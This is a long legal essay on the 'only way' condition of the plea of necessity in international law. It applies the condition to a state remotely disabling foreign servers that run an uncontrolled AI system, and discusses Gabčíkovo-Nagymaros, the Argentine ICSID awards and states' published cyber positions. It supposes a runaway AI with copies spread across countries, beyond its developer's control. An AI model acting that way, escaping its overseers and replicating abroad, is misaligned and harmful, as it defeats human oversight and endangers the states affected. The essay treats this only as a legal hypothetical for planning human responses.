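# What a State Must Try Before Disabling Foreign Servers: The "Only Way" Condition of Necessity

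## The legal problem of switching off servers in another country

Under international law, a state that has broken an obligation to another state can plead necessity to escape responsibility if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Governments have relied on this defence, or a similar argument, in disputes over unpaid debts, seal hunting and a half-built dam. Since 2019, several have also accepted that it can apply to emergencies in computer networks.

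One such emergency would be an AI system that nobody controls any longer, running on rented servers abroad. The country where the servers are located (the host state) did not build the system and has broken no rule by having it on its territory. The company that owns or rents out the servers (the provider) may know only that a customer is using them. Another country (the acting state) has good evidence that the system is about to do serious harm. It has a cyber unit that can shut down the servers from outside the host state, and it is considering this operation, called remote disabling.

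Lawyers have mostly studied this problem by assuming a human attacker. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) imagines a Norwegian gas pipeline whose pressure swings so sharply that it will probably burst within hours. Specialists trace the malware responsible to a server in a town near Moscow. They cannot tell who owns the server, but they could destroy it by injecting their own malware. The legal position of the server's host would barely change if a runaway AI system were responsible instead of malware.

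Some governments already have domestic powers to disable foreign servers. Since 1 October 2026, Japan's police and Self-Defense Forces have been able to enter an attacking server and neutralise it before any damage occurs, according to the テレ朝NEWS television report *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). But a domestic statute does not settle whether this is legal under international law. 山口 (2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, warned that some states would consider the measure a breach of sovereignty if the server is abroad, and suggested that Japan might justify it as a countermeasure or by necessity.

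### What the act may breach

A state needs a defence only if it has breached an international obligation. Here, the obligation it has most likely breached is to respect territorial sovereignty, which gives each state authority over what foreign officials do on its territory. Agents who crossed the border to disconnect the servers would plainly violate it. Governments disagree about whether disabling the servers over a network also violates it, and many have put their views in writing. By July 2025, 33 states, the European Union and the African Union had published official positions on international law in cyberspace, according to the South Korean issue brief *사이버 공간에서의 국제법 적용에 관한 한국 정부 입장의 현재와 미래* (신, 2025).

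Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorted states' positions on when a cyber operation breaches sovereignty into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is a breach, whatever its effects. Most Western governments, and Japan, find a breach only if the operation causes physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with an inherently governmental function. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of cyber law by an international group of experts, uses the same test. The third camp wants to keep its freedom to operate in other countries' networks. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty has become a binding rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on intervention, which covers only coercion of another government's choices. The United States has avoided committing itself.

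The first two camps nearly agree on remote disabling, since a server that has stopped has lost its functionality. However, Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) pointed out in *The Plea of Necessity* that states which accept the rule are clear only about damage, injury and permanent loss of function, and that the threshold below that is unsettled. Nearly everyone would therefore consider permanently wiping the machines a breach, while suspending them for an hour is a breach for France and an open question for Japan.

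On the British view, there may be no breach in either case, and if there is none, the acting state needs no defence. Relying on that view would be rash, because the host state brings the claim and the tribunal will apply customary law as it finds it, whatever the acting state believes. In 2021 Arimatsu and Schmitt found no other state that shared the British position. Kurosaki argues that custom is now moving towards the French position, because governments increasingly want legal protection for their own AI data and models. That prediction rests on governments' interests, and Kurosaki concedes that counting states does not establish custom. Still, a government that assumes a breach and prepares its defence loses little if the tribunal later finds none.

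### The conditions in Article 25

The standard statement of the necessity defence is Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, adopted in 2001 and later published with an official commentary (International Law Commission, 2007). The Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, but left open whether to adopt them formally (United Nations, *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2012). International courts and other bodies had nonetheless referred to the Articles or the commentary in 154 instances by January 2010, according to the same volume. The leading case on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), in which Hungary invoked necessity to excuse its withdrawal from a joint dam project with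 its neighbour. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea but accepted that the main conditions of what is now Article 25 reflect customary law.

The drafters put the article in the negative. A state may not invoke necessity unless its act satisfies paragraph 1, and paragraph 2 then closes off two situations altogether. Taken apart, the conditions are these:

- The interest at stake must be "essential" (paragraph 1(a)). The Commission refused to draw up a list, because the answer depends on the circumstances. The Dutch government has named the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system.
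- The peril must be "grave and imminent" (also 1(a)). The evidence has to establish it objectively. A distant peril can qualify if it is certain enough.
- The act must be the "only way" to safeguard the interest (also 1(a)).
- The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states whose rights it infringes, or of the international community as a whole (1(b)).
- The obligation that the state breaks must not itself rule out necessity, as some humanitarian treaties do (2(a)).
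- The state must not have contributed to the situation (2(b)). The Commission added in its commentary that the contribution has to be substantial.

All of them must hold together, and the acting state is not the sole judge of whether they do.

Two of these conditions could cause trouble in an AI case even before the question of alternatives arises. If the rented servers share a building or a control system with the host's hospitals or payment network, switching them off may seriously impair an essential interest of the host. Arimatsu and Schmitt hold that the plea then fails, even if the acting state faces far worse harm. The Commission's commentary is a little less strict, as it allows for a reasonable assessment of the competing interests. The rule on contribution could be a problem for any state where the AI system was developed. The Court found that Hungary had helped to bring about its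 predicament "by act or omission", and a host could argue that lax supervision of a developer at home was such an omission.

According to Lahmann, most pleas of necessity have nevertheless failed on the "only way" condition, because international courts read it very strictly. An acting state can establish a grave peril from its own intelligence about the AI system, but to show that disabling the servers was the only way, it has to know what other people could have done. This includes whether the host's authorities could have seized the machines, whether the provider could have closed the account, and whether the developer (the company or laboratory that built the system) could still have stopped it. The state also has to consider whether filtering traffic at home would have been enough.

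The acting state also has to prove that its plea of necessity is justified. The Articles contain no rules of evidence, but the Commission's commentary sets out the usual position. The host state, as claimant, would first have to establish that the acting state disabled the servers and that this violated an obligation. If the acting state then pleads necessity, the burden of proof shifts to it, partly because it is often the only one that knows the facts that might excuse it. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the Court was not convinced that Hungary had no other course open, and that doubt counted against Hungary.

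Even a successful plea does not end the acting state's duty to respect the host's sovereignty, which applies in full again as soon as the emergency is over. Article 27 also leaves open whether the state must pay compensation for material loss, and Hungary accepted in its own case that it would owe some. The Commission reasoned that without compensation, a state could shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent third state.

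### Necessity and the other defences

Necessity is one of six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness" in the Articles. Force majeure, which covers involuntary acts, and distress, which covers an official saving lives in their care, have little to do with servers. The other three might justify remote disabling, but on quite different facts.

| Ground | What triggers it | Against whom it works | Must the acting state attribute the harm to a state? |
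|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The host's valid agreement, given before or during the act | The consenting state, within the limits it set | No |
| Self-defence | An armed attack, possibly by cyber means | The attacker; states dispute whether it permits action inside a state that is not responsible | Disputed |
| Countermeasures | An earlier wrongful act by a state | Only the state responsible for that act | Yes |
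| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | Any state whose rights the act infringes, blameless or not | No |

The host state's consent is the simplest legal basis for the operation. A state that has consented has no legal complaint as long as the operation stays within what it agreed to. The host state must actually give its consent, so the acting state cannot presume it or rely on the provider's permission instead. Asking also matters to a plea of necessity, which is hard to sustain if the host state is willing and able to deal with the system itself.

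Self-defence depends on an armed attack. O'Meara (2025), in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, accepts that a cyber operation can amount to one. However, the International Court of Justice has reserved the term for the gravest uses of force and has shown unease about attackers with no clear connection to a state. An AI system that nobody controls would lack that connection, and its actions may also fall short of the required gravity. Arimatsu and Schmitt noted in 2021 that no state had relied on self-defence in responding to a hostile cyber operation.

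A state cannot justify the shutdown as a countermeasure, because the host state has done nothing wrong unless it had a duty to act and breached it. Most states that have taken a firm position hold that a government must take feasible steps to end cyber operations from its territory that seriously harm other states. A host that knew about the AI system and did nothing might breach that duty and expose itself to countermeasures. Israel, however, denies that the duty exists in cyberspace, and a host that tried to stop the system but could not would not have breached it.

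A state can invoke necessity even if the host state did nothing wrong and no one has identified who caused the danger. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, observed that a natural disaster can create a state of necessity, as can a hostile operation. For this purpose, a runaway AI system is probably closer to a natural disaster than to a hostile operation. Norway has told the United Nations that an injured state may, under certain conditions, disrupt a wrongful cyber operation that uses a third country's infrastructure, even though this violates that country's sovereignty.

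The "only way" condition has an old precedent in the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces entered United States territory and destroyed an American-owned ship that was carrying recruits and supplies to insurgents in Canada. Lawyers usually cite the incident as one of self-defence, but the International Law Commission regards it as a case of necessity. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, objected to hostile acts on the territory of "a Power at Peace" and demanded proof of a necessity "leaving no choice of means", which is very nearly the same condition.

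A defence that can be used against innocent states is open to abuse. Germany pleaded necessity when it occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, and in 1998 the United Kingdom objected to the Commission's draft, arguing that states would abuse it. Schaller, who shares this concern, knew of no case by 2017 in which a state had invoked necessity in response to a cyber incident. Since then France, Germany, the Netherlands and others have accepted that the plea can apply in cyberspace, and Japan has said that a state may invoke it when the requirements of Article 25 are met. A tribunal would find very little in these statements of principle about what a government must have tried first, and Kurosaki still called the plea "narrow and contested" in 2026.

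Under Article 26, necessity also cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no state may depart from it. The ban on aggression is one such norm. Remotely disabling servers will rarely look like aggression, but it might count as a use of force, and experts disagree about whether the whole prohibition on force is peremptory. Schaller thinks it is, so that necessity can never justify military action. Arimatsu and Schmitt think only the narrower ban on aggression is peremptory, because states may lawfully use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records no agreement among its experts on whether necessity ever permits force. The dispute matters for servers because, as Arimatsu and Schmitt note, an operation that destroys nothing and injures nobody may still be a use of force if it permanently stops a system from working.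 Pausing the servers is therefore less likely to count as force than wiping them.

### The order of the decision

The acting state will have to prove its case, so it should make the decision in the order in which a tribunal will examine it. It first lists every other course that might protect the interest, whether taken alone or with others, and tests whether each would stop the harm. It then fixes the window, which is the time between the decision to respond and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm, and rules out any alternative that would work too late. For example, a request that takes two days to answer is no use in a window of six hours. If no alternative remains, the state may disable the servers, but only as many of them, and only for as long, as the danger requires. It should keep the evidence for each step from the start, because a tribunal should judge the choice by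 what the state could reasonably have known at the time.

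## How strictly "only way" is read

The reading of "only" determines how many alternatives the acting state has to rule out. Remote disabling will often satisfy the condition if a state may pass over an option because it is slow, awkward or expensive, but seldom if any other lawful option defeats the plea. The International Law Commission took the second, stricter view in paragraph 15 of its commentary on Article 25, and international courts have nearly always agreed.

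### The Commission's explanation

According to paragraph 15, a state cannot plead necessity if it had other lawful means of protecting the interest, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". Suppose the acting state could keep its power grid safe by running it on manual control for two days, at a cost of several hundred million euros. It cannot disable a foreign server worth a few thousand euros and plead necessity, even though that would cost far less overall. The rule protects the rights of the host state, which has done nothing wrong, rather than minimizing total costs. Without it, those rights could be overridden whenever respecting them was expensive for someone else.

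Arbitrators reasoned this way long before the Commission set out the rule. In the *Russian Indemnity* case, the Ottoman Empire blamed its late payment of a debt to Russia on extreme financial difficulty. The tribunal accepted that such a defence could exist, but thought it a "manifest exaggeration" to say that paying 6 million francs, or borrowing the money, would have put the empire in danger. The empire could have taken out a loan, although it would have had to pay interest.

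The commentary's exact phrase is "other (otherwise lawful) means", and the words in brackets matter when a state has to choose between two breaches. If it can stop the AI system by disabling either a server in one foreign country or a server in another, neither act is literally the only way, and a very literal judge could reject the plea for both. On the Commission's wording neither option rules out the other, because both are unlawful. (The committee that reviewed the award in *Enron*, one of many cases about Argentina's economic crisis, later treated something close to this as a possible reading of the condition.)

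The Commission also read "way" broadly, to include what a state could do with other states or through an international organisation, as well as what it could do alone. The commentary gives the example of conserving a fishery through the regional fisheries agency. Canada and Spain had a similar dispute in 1995, when Canadian officials seized a Spanish fishing ship, the *Estai*, on the high seas. Canada considered the regional organisation's conservation measures ineffective and said it had to stop the overfishing. Spain answered that the arrest violated the organisation's own convention. The International Court of Justice found it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on how badly a joint arrangement has to fail before a state may act alone. A state that wants to disable foreign servers would face the same uncertainty if it asked another government for help and got a slow or half-hearted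 answer.

Paragraph 16 of the commentary is a little more generous. The Commission recognised there that informed experts may disagree about whether a proposed measure is the only one available. It then said that some uncertainty about the future need not disqualify a state, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. That proviso covers only the peril, and the Commission did not say what should happen if all the experts agree that the AI system is dangerous but half of them think the provider could have dealt with it.

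Article 24, on distress, is good evidence that the drafters meant the words "only way" in Article 25 literally. Under Article 24, an official who breaks an obligation in order to save lives must have had "no other reasonable way" of doing so. The Commission explained that it wanted to give the official some flexibility in choosing what to do, while keeping the defence exceptional. The drafters used the word "reasonable" for pilots and ships' captains, then left it out of the next article. They also knew of a third formula, which they quoted in a footnote. The convention on dumping waste at sea permits emergency dumping if it "appears to be the only way of averting the threat". A captain who makes an honest mistake might satisfy that wording, but Article 25 requires that the act "is" the only way, not that it "appears to be".

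The test for distress is softer, but a plea can still fail it. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, France pleaded distress after removing two of its officers from the Pacific island of Hao, where an agreement with New Zealand required them to stay. The tribunal accepted the plea for the first officer, who faced a real medical danger. It rejected the plea for the second, who was pregnant and wanted to see her dying father, because her life was never at risk and there were excellent medical facilities nearby. Judges therefore consider what else the state could have done under both distress and necessity. A state pleading distress can answer that the alternative was unreasonable, but under the Commission's commentary, a state pleading necessity cannot.

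### What courts have counted as another way

The fullest judicial discussion of alternatives is in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), a dispute over half-built dams on the Danube. A 1977 treaty required Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build and run the dams together. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, arguing that the project endangered the environment, particularly drinking water.

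Hungary's most pressing worry was that the downstream dam at Nagymaros would lower the riverbed and so threaten Budapest's water supply. The Court replied that even if this danger was serious, Hungary could have discharged gravel into the river below the dam at regular intervals. It could also have treated river water for the city. Both governments accepted that treatment was possible. It would clearly have cost more, as would the other measures, but the Court said that the extra cost did not decide the matter.

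At Gabčíkovo, further upstream, Hungary feared for the groundwater, plants and animals of the river plain. The Court noted that one of the dams, Dunakiliti, stood on Hungarian territory, and that Hungary could have built the works needed to regulate the flow into the old riverbed and its side-arms. The treaty also allowed either party to withdraw more than its agreed quantity of water if it accepted a smaller share of the electricity. The two governments were also already negotiating, and the talks might have led to changes in the project and longer deadlines.

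Hungary could have taken most of these steps on its own territory, with ordinary engineering and without breaking the treaty. The Court did not require proof that they would have solved the whole problem, and said of the Gabčíkovo sector only that Hungary "seemed to be in a position to control at least partially" how the water was distributed. If a partial remedy was enough to count against Hungary, a host state could argue that partial remedies should count against an acting state too. That argument is weaker because the Court had already found that the dangers were uncertain and not imminent, so its remarks on alternatives were a second reason for a result it had already reached. A state with six hours to stop an AI system also has far fewer options than one that can spend years adding gravel to a river.

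In other cases, judges have rejected the plea without naming an alternative. The United Nations volume on state responsibility reproduces a 1991 award in a dispute between Burundi and LAFICO, a Libyan investment company that held shares in a joint Libyan-Burundian holding company. Burundi had taken measures against LAFICO's rights as a shareholder. The tribunal declined to say whether the Commission's draft article on necessity was appropriate, but applied it. It found that the measures did not appear to have been the only means of protecting an essential interest of Burundi.

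The International Court of Justice was nearly as brief in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. It was "not convinced" that building the wall "along the route chosen" was the only means of protecting Israel's interests. By referring to the route, the Court was comparing the wall with, among other things, the same wall built elsewhere. Similarly, the alternatives to a remote operation against servers include smaller versions of the same operation. If the acting state wiped sixty machines when it could have paused ten, a tribunal can reject the plea without considering police requests or network filters.

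The acting state carries the burden of proof, so it must show why each alternative was unavailable, including any that the host state raises for the first time at the hearing. It cannot rely on the judges to identify what else it should have done.

Two further pleas failed this condition because the argument was hopeless. In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999), Guinea had tried to apply its customs laws in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea beyond its territorial waters, to collect tax on gas oil sold to fishing vessels. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that, however essential that revenue was, nobody could suggest that extending customs law to the zone was the only means of protecting it.

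The second case, *(DS)2 v. Madagascar*, arose from a riot in January 2009 in which about a thousand people looted and burned a clothing factory in the port of Mahajanga. According to a security company's reports, the gendarmes fired a few shots in the air, took cover behind a building and left at about half past midnight while the looting continued. The factory's Belgian investors argued that the state could have sent a unit earlier, placed ten to fifteen men at each gate, used warning shots to control the site and stayed until the crowd dispersed. Madagascar pleaded necessity. Lahmann reports that the tribunal found in 2020 that the idea that police inaction was the "only way" was plainly baseless.

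These decisions support Lahmann's point that pleas of necessity usually fail on this condition. But the states that lost mostly had weak claims. Hungary faced only a remote danger, Guinea wanted tax revenue, and Madagascar was defending its failure to act. None of them had to stop a specific, well-documented threat within hours. A judge could have reached the same results with a much looser test, so the decisions are weaker evidence of how the strict test would apply to remote disabling than one might expect from their number.

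### The Argentine crisis

Argentina had a better case. Its economy collapsed in 2001 and 2002, and foreign investors challenged its emergency measures before tribunals of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Three of those tribunals considered the crisis under the same treaty with the United States and disagreed about whether Argentina had any other way to respond.

In *CMS* (2005), the tribunal found the Commission's sentence about costlier and less convenient means persuasive and concluded that Argentina's measures were not the only steps available. In *Sempra* (2007), the tribunal said that experience around the world showed "there are always many approaches" to resolving an economic crisis, so it was difficult to argue that Argentina had only one. If applied consistently, this reasoning would prevent any government from pleading necessity in an economic crisis, however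 severe, because economists can always propose another policy.

Between these two awards, the tribunal in *LG&E* (2006) excused Argentina for its breaches between 1 December 2001 and 26 April 2003. It repeated that the act must be the only means available and found that Argentina had met the requirements. This is the most helpful decision for a state pleading necessity, but it would help less in a dispute over servers. The tribunal relied first on the investment treaty's own emergency clause, Article XI, which allowed measures necessary for public order or essential security. It used Article 25 to support its conclusion, adding that the Article 25 analysis did not establish the defence on its own. A state that breaches another's sovereignty by disabling servers is breaking a customary rule that has no such clause, so it has to satisfy Article 25 directly.

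The disagreement is still unresolved. IISD's *Argentina suffers damaging consequences of arbitrary electricity sector reforms* describes another failed plea arising from the same crisis, in *AES v. Argentina*. In its award of 30 May 2025, the tribunal ordered Argentina to pay AES, an American electricity company, $715.9 million. It rejected the plea under Article 25 because Argentina had contributed to the crisis, which is a separate condition from the "only way". Argentina's defence under the treaty's emergency clause also failed. Wolters Kluwer's *AES v. Argentina ICSID Award* reports that most of the challenged measures dated from after May 2003, when earlier tribunals had held that the crisis was over, and that they lacked the necessity or proportionality the clause required.

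### The Torrey Canyon

The incident that comes closest to satisfying the condition never reached a court. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground on submerged rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began spilling large amounts of oil that threatened the English coast. After various attempts to deal with the wreck and the oil failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, which worked. Britain offered no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and said it had decided to bomb the ship only after all other means had failed. No government protested. The International Law Commission includes the episode among its examples of necessity, and states later agreed on a convention for similar emergencies.

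The case resembles disabling a foreign server in that the danger came from an object, the state responsible for it had no hostile intention, and the acting state destroyed it to protect itself. Britain had also tried the alternatives and watched them fail, which is far better evidence than a memorandum predicting that they would. But the ship was on the high seas, so the bombing did not intrude on another state's territory. Britain also never pleaded necessity, so the absence of protest shows that other governments tolerated the result, but not what legal rule they thought Britain had satisfied. Liberia may just not have wanted to defend a leaking wreck.

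### The argument for "reasonable means"

Paddeu and Waibel (2022), in *Necessity 20 Years On*, call the "only way" condition unduly strict, "virtually impossible to prove" and wholly unrealistic for large crises such as pandemics or financial collapses. As Lahmann sets out their argument, such a crisis has many causes, and a government has to respond with several measures at once, such as restricting bank withdrawals, freezing prices, suspending debt payments and borrowing abroad. No single measure will end the crisis, so none can be the only way to end it. A tribunal that asks whether the state could have managed without one of the measures will nearly always answer yes. It could ask the same question about each of the others and so condemn the whole package, although the country plainly needed a combination of measures.

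This criticism is convincing for *Sempra*, where the tribunal treated the existence of many possible policies as nearly enough to defeat the plea. Paddeu and Waibel see some improvement in a few recent investment tribunals, including the one in *Unión Fenosa v. Egypt* (2018), which have taken more care to ask whether the state really had an alternative when it made its choice. They also object that judges rely on hindsight, using knowledge the state could not have had at the time.

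Paparinskis went further in 2020 and suggested that state practice might gradually turn the condition into a duty to use "reasonable means". A court would then ask whether a sensible government could have chosen the measure, rather than whether it had an alternative. This would be a large change for the acting state, because an alternative that was very expensive or disruptive would no longer automatically defeat its plea.

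Lahmann replied in 2023 that governments had taken no steps in that direction, and doubted that they should, because a looser test would make the plea easier to abuse. James Crawford, the Commission's last special rapporteur on state responsibility, had earlier written that "only" here "means 'only'". He knew how the condition could hurt a client's case, having been one of Hungary's counsel in the Danube case.

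Governments are unlikely to soften the text itself soon. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* summarizes the 2025 session of the General Assembly's legal committee. Several delegations there wanted to turn the Articles into a treaty, while others feared that negotiations would upset the balance in them. The committee adopted a resolution that leaves the question open, and the Assembly will return to it in 2028. Until then, a move towards reasonable means would have to come from tribunals or from what states say and do.

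### What governments say about cyber emergencies

Such a move would most likely appear in the positions that governments have published on cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a page in an online guide to cyber law from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, quotes eight of these positions. They differ widely in how much they cover alternatives.

| State | Year | What it says about alternatives |
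|---|---|---|
| France | 2019 | Nothing; it says that its measures would remain peaceful and do no serious harm to a vital interest of the other state |
| Netherlands | 2019 | "No other way to respond", and later "no other real possibility of taking action" |
| Germany | 2021 | Quotes the "only way" condition from Article 25 |
| Japan | 2021 | Refers to the requirements of Article 25 |
| Norway | 2021 | The "only way" must be temporary non-compliance with a less weighty or less urgent obligation |
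| Switzerland | 2021 | Repeats the "only way" condition |
| Sweden | 2022 | Nothing specific; it refers to "certain strict conditions" |
| Czech Republic | 2024 | "Only way", meaning that there is "no other real possibility" of addressing the peril |

France and Sweden do not mention the condition, but they probably have not dropped it. Sweden says that necessity will "only rarely" be available, and France covers the whole subject in a short paragraph. Norway's example of an operation against infrastructure in a third country is more favorable to the acting state, but Norway does not say what that state must have tried first.

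Only the Dutch and Czech texts explain the condition in different words. An acting state could fairly rely on the Dutch wording, "no other real possibility", to dismiss options that exist only on paper, such as a hotline that nobody answers or a legal request to a ministry that has no power over the provider. But an option can be real without being reasonable. Disconnecting a national payment network for a day may be ruinously expensive, and many people would call it unreasonable to expect, but it is a real possibility if it would work. On that reading, both governments are still within the Commission's commentary, and the Dutch text also lists "no other way" among its conditions. The Czech position also ties the peril to the evidence reasonably available at the time, which is the Commission's own language from paragraph 16.

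The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is no less strict. Its Rule 26 requires the act to be the sole means of safeguarding the interest, whether or not the peril is cyber in nature. The manual adds that a state does not lose the plea merely because it failed to protect its own networks. Lahmann thinks this is too lenient, now that governments have repeatedly agreed that basic network security is part of responsible behaviour. But even Lahmann would deal with past neglect under the condition on contribution. The "only way" condition is assessed when the peril becomes imminent, and by then a software update that the state should have installed last year is no longer an alternative.

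None of this amounts to the shift in practice that Paparinskis thought possible. A government planning a remote operation in 2026 should assume that the strict test applies.

### Does a cyber emergency have only a few remedies?

Lahmann also gives the critics a more practical answer, that the strict test may be fair enough in a cyber emergency even if it is unfair to a government in a financial crisis. A cyber incident usually has a single source that specialists can identify, at least in principle, and there are few ways to stop it. In the gas pipeline example, the malware takes its instructions from one server. The technicians can disconnect the pipeline's controls, ask somebody to stop the server or stop it themselves. A tribunal can assess these options without having to devise a national economic policy. Lahmann would still warn judges against hindsight, and would give the benefit of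 the doubt to a state that had openly followed a prepared plan moving from mild to more intrusive steps.

An AI system might not have a single source. Suppose forty copies are running on rented servers in several countries. If one server coordinates the rest, and the others can do nothing without it, the situation is much like the pipeline. Lahmann's answer holds, because the acting state has one target and the tribunal has one set of alternatives to examine.

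It is less secure if every copy can do the harm by itself, because the acting state then has to stop all forty to protect its interest. Suppose twelve of them are in one host state, which brings a claim. Looked at alone, disabling those twelve was not a way to prevent the harm, let alone the only way, because the other twenty-eight could still have caused it. This is a smaller version of the problem Paddeu and Waibel described. The sensible solution is for the tribunal to treat the shutdown of all forty copies as one operation when it asks whether the operation could work.

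The acting state needs to explain separately for each host state, and perhaps for each provider, why it had no lawful alternative. One host may have a cyber unit that answers within minutes, while another may have no functioning government. If the first host could have stopped its twelve servers in time, the acting state had a lawful way of dealing with them, and the chaos in the second country does not excuse intruding on the first.

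A third arrangement gives the acting state more alternatives than the pipeline case does. Suppose the attack needs so much computing power that the system can carry it out only with at least thirty of its forty copies. Stopping any eleven would then be enough. If fifteen copies are on the acting state's own territory, it can switch off eleven of them under its own law, and it could not plead necessity for disabling a foreign server. If only five are at home, it needs to stop six more abroad, and any six will do. One cooperative host state with six servers would therefore defeat the plea against all the other hosts, even if all of them had refused to help. Before acting, the state would need to know where the copies are and how many the system needs.

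These cases are simplified. In practice, the copies might move or multiply while the state works through its list. If a lawful step stopped ten copies but ten new ones appeared elsewhere, it would not protect the interest and so would not count as an alternative. But it would be risky to assume without evidence that a step will fail in this way.

So Lahmann's description fits a system with a central server much better than one whose copies work independently. An AI system can also have more people in a position to stop it than a piece of malware does, including a developer that may want to help. Even so, the comparison with a financial crisis is weak. There are fairly definite answers to whether a host will act, whether a provider can suspend an account and whether a developer still has a working off switch, even if nobody knows them in time. There may be many such questions when the servers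 are in several countries, but a tribunal can take them one at a time. It would have much more trouble deciding whether Argentina should have devalued its currency earlier. The strict test is therefore workable for a dispersed AI system, as long as judges do not require each server's shutdown to have been enough on its own to prevent the harm.

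## Which alternatives count

A host state can always name something else the acting state might have done, but some of these suggestions will not be alternatives in the legal sense. The acting state can disregard a step that would itself have broken international law, that it could not really have taken, or that would not have protected the interest well enough.

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Necessity in International Law*, Manton (2016) accepts that "only" should be read literally, but argues that some tribunals have applied the condition unrealistically because they never asked whether the alternatives were feasible and effective. The idea appears in the *Neptune* arbitration of 1797, where one commissioner wrote that a state could not act until other means had been "tried and found inadequate".

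Manton considers an alternative feasible if the state can take it without endangering another of its essential interests. A step that is merely "more costly or less convenient", such as running the power grid manually for two days, therefore still counts. Disconnecting the national payment network might not count, since the Dutch government regards the banking system as an essential interest.

Argentina's crisis shows why both questions matter. Some tribunals thought that Argentina could have replaced the peso with the dollar. But it would have needed large dollar reserves to buy up the pesos, and it had used up much of its reserves during 2001. Tying the peso to the dollar had also arguably contributed to the crisis, so adopting the dollar might not have helped.

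### Two readings of "only way"

The fullest discussion of what counts as an alternative comes from another Argentine case. The American energy company Enron had invested in Argentina's privatised gas industry, which charged in dollars. Martinez's *Understanding the Debate Over Necessity* recounts that an emergency law in January 2002 ended the fixed exchange rate and converted those charges into pesos, which were rapidly losing value. Enron brought a claim, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

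The tribunal rejected the plea in 2007. It relied on a report by the economist Sebastián Edwards, who described other policies Argentina could have followed. For example, it could have devalued the peso without converting dollar contracts, and helped people who had borrowed in dollars. A committee of three later annulled this finding in ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010). The committee held that Edwards had answered an economic question, and that the tribunal had adopted his answer without deciding whether any of those policies was an alternative under Article 25. Judges could easily make the same mistake in a case about servers. An engineer may be right that the acting state could have filtered the traffic, but the judges must still decide whether filtering counts as an alternative.

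The committee described two ways to read "only way". On the literal reading, the plea succeeds only if there were "genuinely no other measures" the state could have taken. On what might be called the lesser-breach reading, another measure defeats the plea only if it would have protected the interest without breaking international law, or with a less serious breach. The committee thought a tribunal could adopt either reading, but accepted that the literal one would rarely, if ever, allow a government to plead necessity in an economic crisis.

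Manton doubts that these readings really conflict. The Commission's commentary already refers to "otherwise lawful" means, so lawyers usually understand the condition as "only lawful way". The one exception is that a state whose options all breach the same obligation must choose the one that breaches it least. Otherwise it could choose the most intrusive operation and defend it on the ground that the less intrusive ones were also unlawful.

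### One account or the whole data centre

Suppose the AI system runs from a single customer account in a large data centre. The acting state could break into the account and stop the programs, or it could disable the entire centre, which would cut off several thousand unrelated customers. On the French view, both operations would breach sovereignty.

Under the literal reading, neither entering the account nor disabling the data centre is the only way. A plea of necessity would fail even for entering the account, because a more destructive operation was also possible. That result is not sensible, which is a good reason to prefer the lesser-breach reading. On that reading, the option of entering the account defeats a plea for disabling the data centre, but not the other way round.

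The break-in looks like the lesser breach because it infringes the same obligation to the same state and stops far fewer machines. Governments that find a breach only where there is damage or loss of functionality might regard it as lawful. It would then be a lawful alternative, and disabling the data centre would fail the "only way" condition on any reading. But the break-in counts as an alternative only if it would work. If the system has copies under other customers' names in the same building, closing one account will not protect anything.

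Comparing breaches is harder when the obligations differ. Disabling a data centre in one country for an hour might infringe only sovereignty, while entering an account in another might break a specific treaty promise not to interfere with that country's networks. Manton's exception covers lesser breaches of the same obligation. The ICSID committee's wording could cover any less serious breach of international law, but the committee did not explain how to measure seriousness. A government choosing between two different kinds of breach cannot be sure which one a tribunal would consider worse.

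### A lawful measure that will probably fail

The committee also asked whether an alternative's likely effectiveness matters. It imagined a state choosing between two measures. One would break international law and is 90% likely to be 90% effective. The other is lawful, but only 50% likely to be 60% effective. Does the lawful measure defeat the plea of necessity, or can the state say it took the only way with "a very high chance of being very effective"?

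The committee did not do the arithmetic, but it is simple if "effective" means the share of the harm prevented, and if a measure that fails prevents none of it:

- Unlawful measure: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- Lawful measure: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

A state facing €10 billion of damage would expect to lose €1.9 billion if it took the unlawful measure and €7 billion if it took the lawful one.

The plea fails on the literal reading of "only way" because the state had another measure available, and on the lesser-breach reading because that measure involved no breach at all. To succeed on either reading, the state must also argue that the measure was too weak to "safeguard" the interest and so does not count as a way of doing so.

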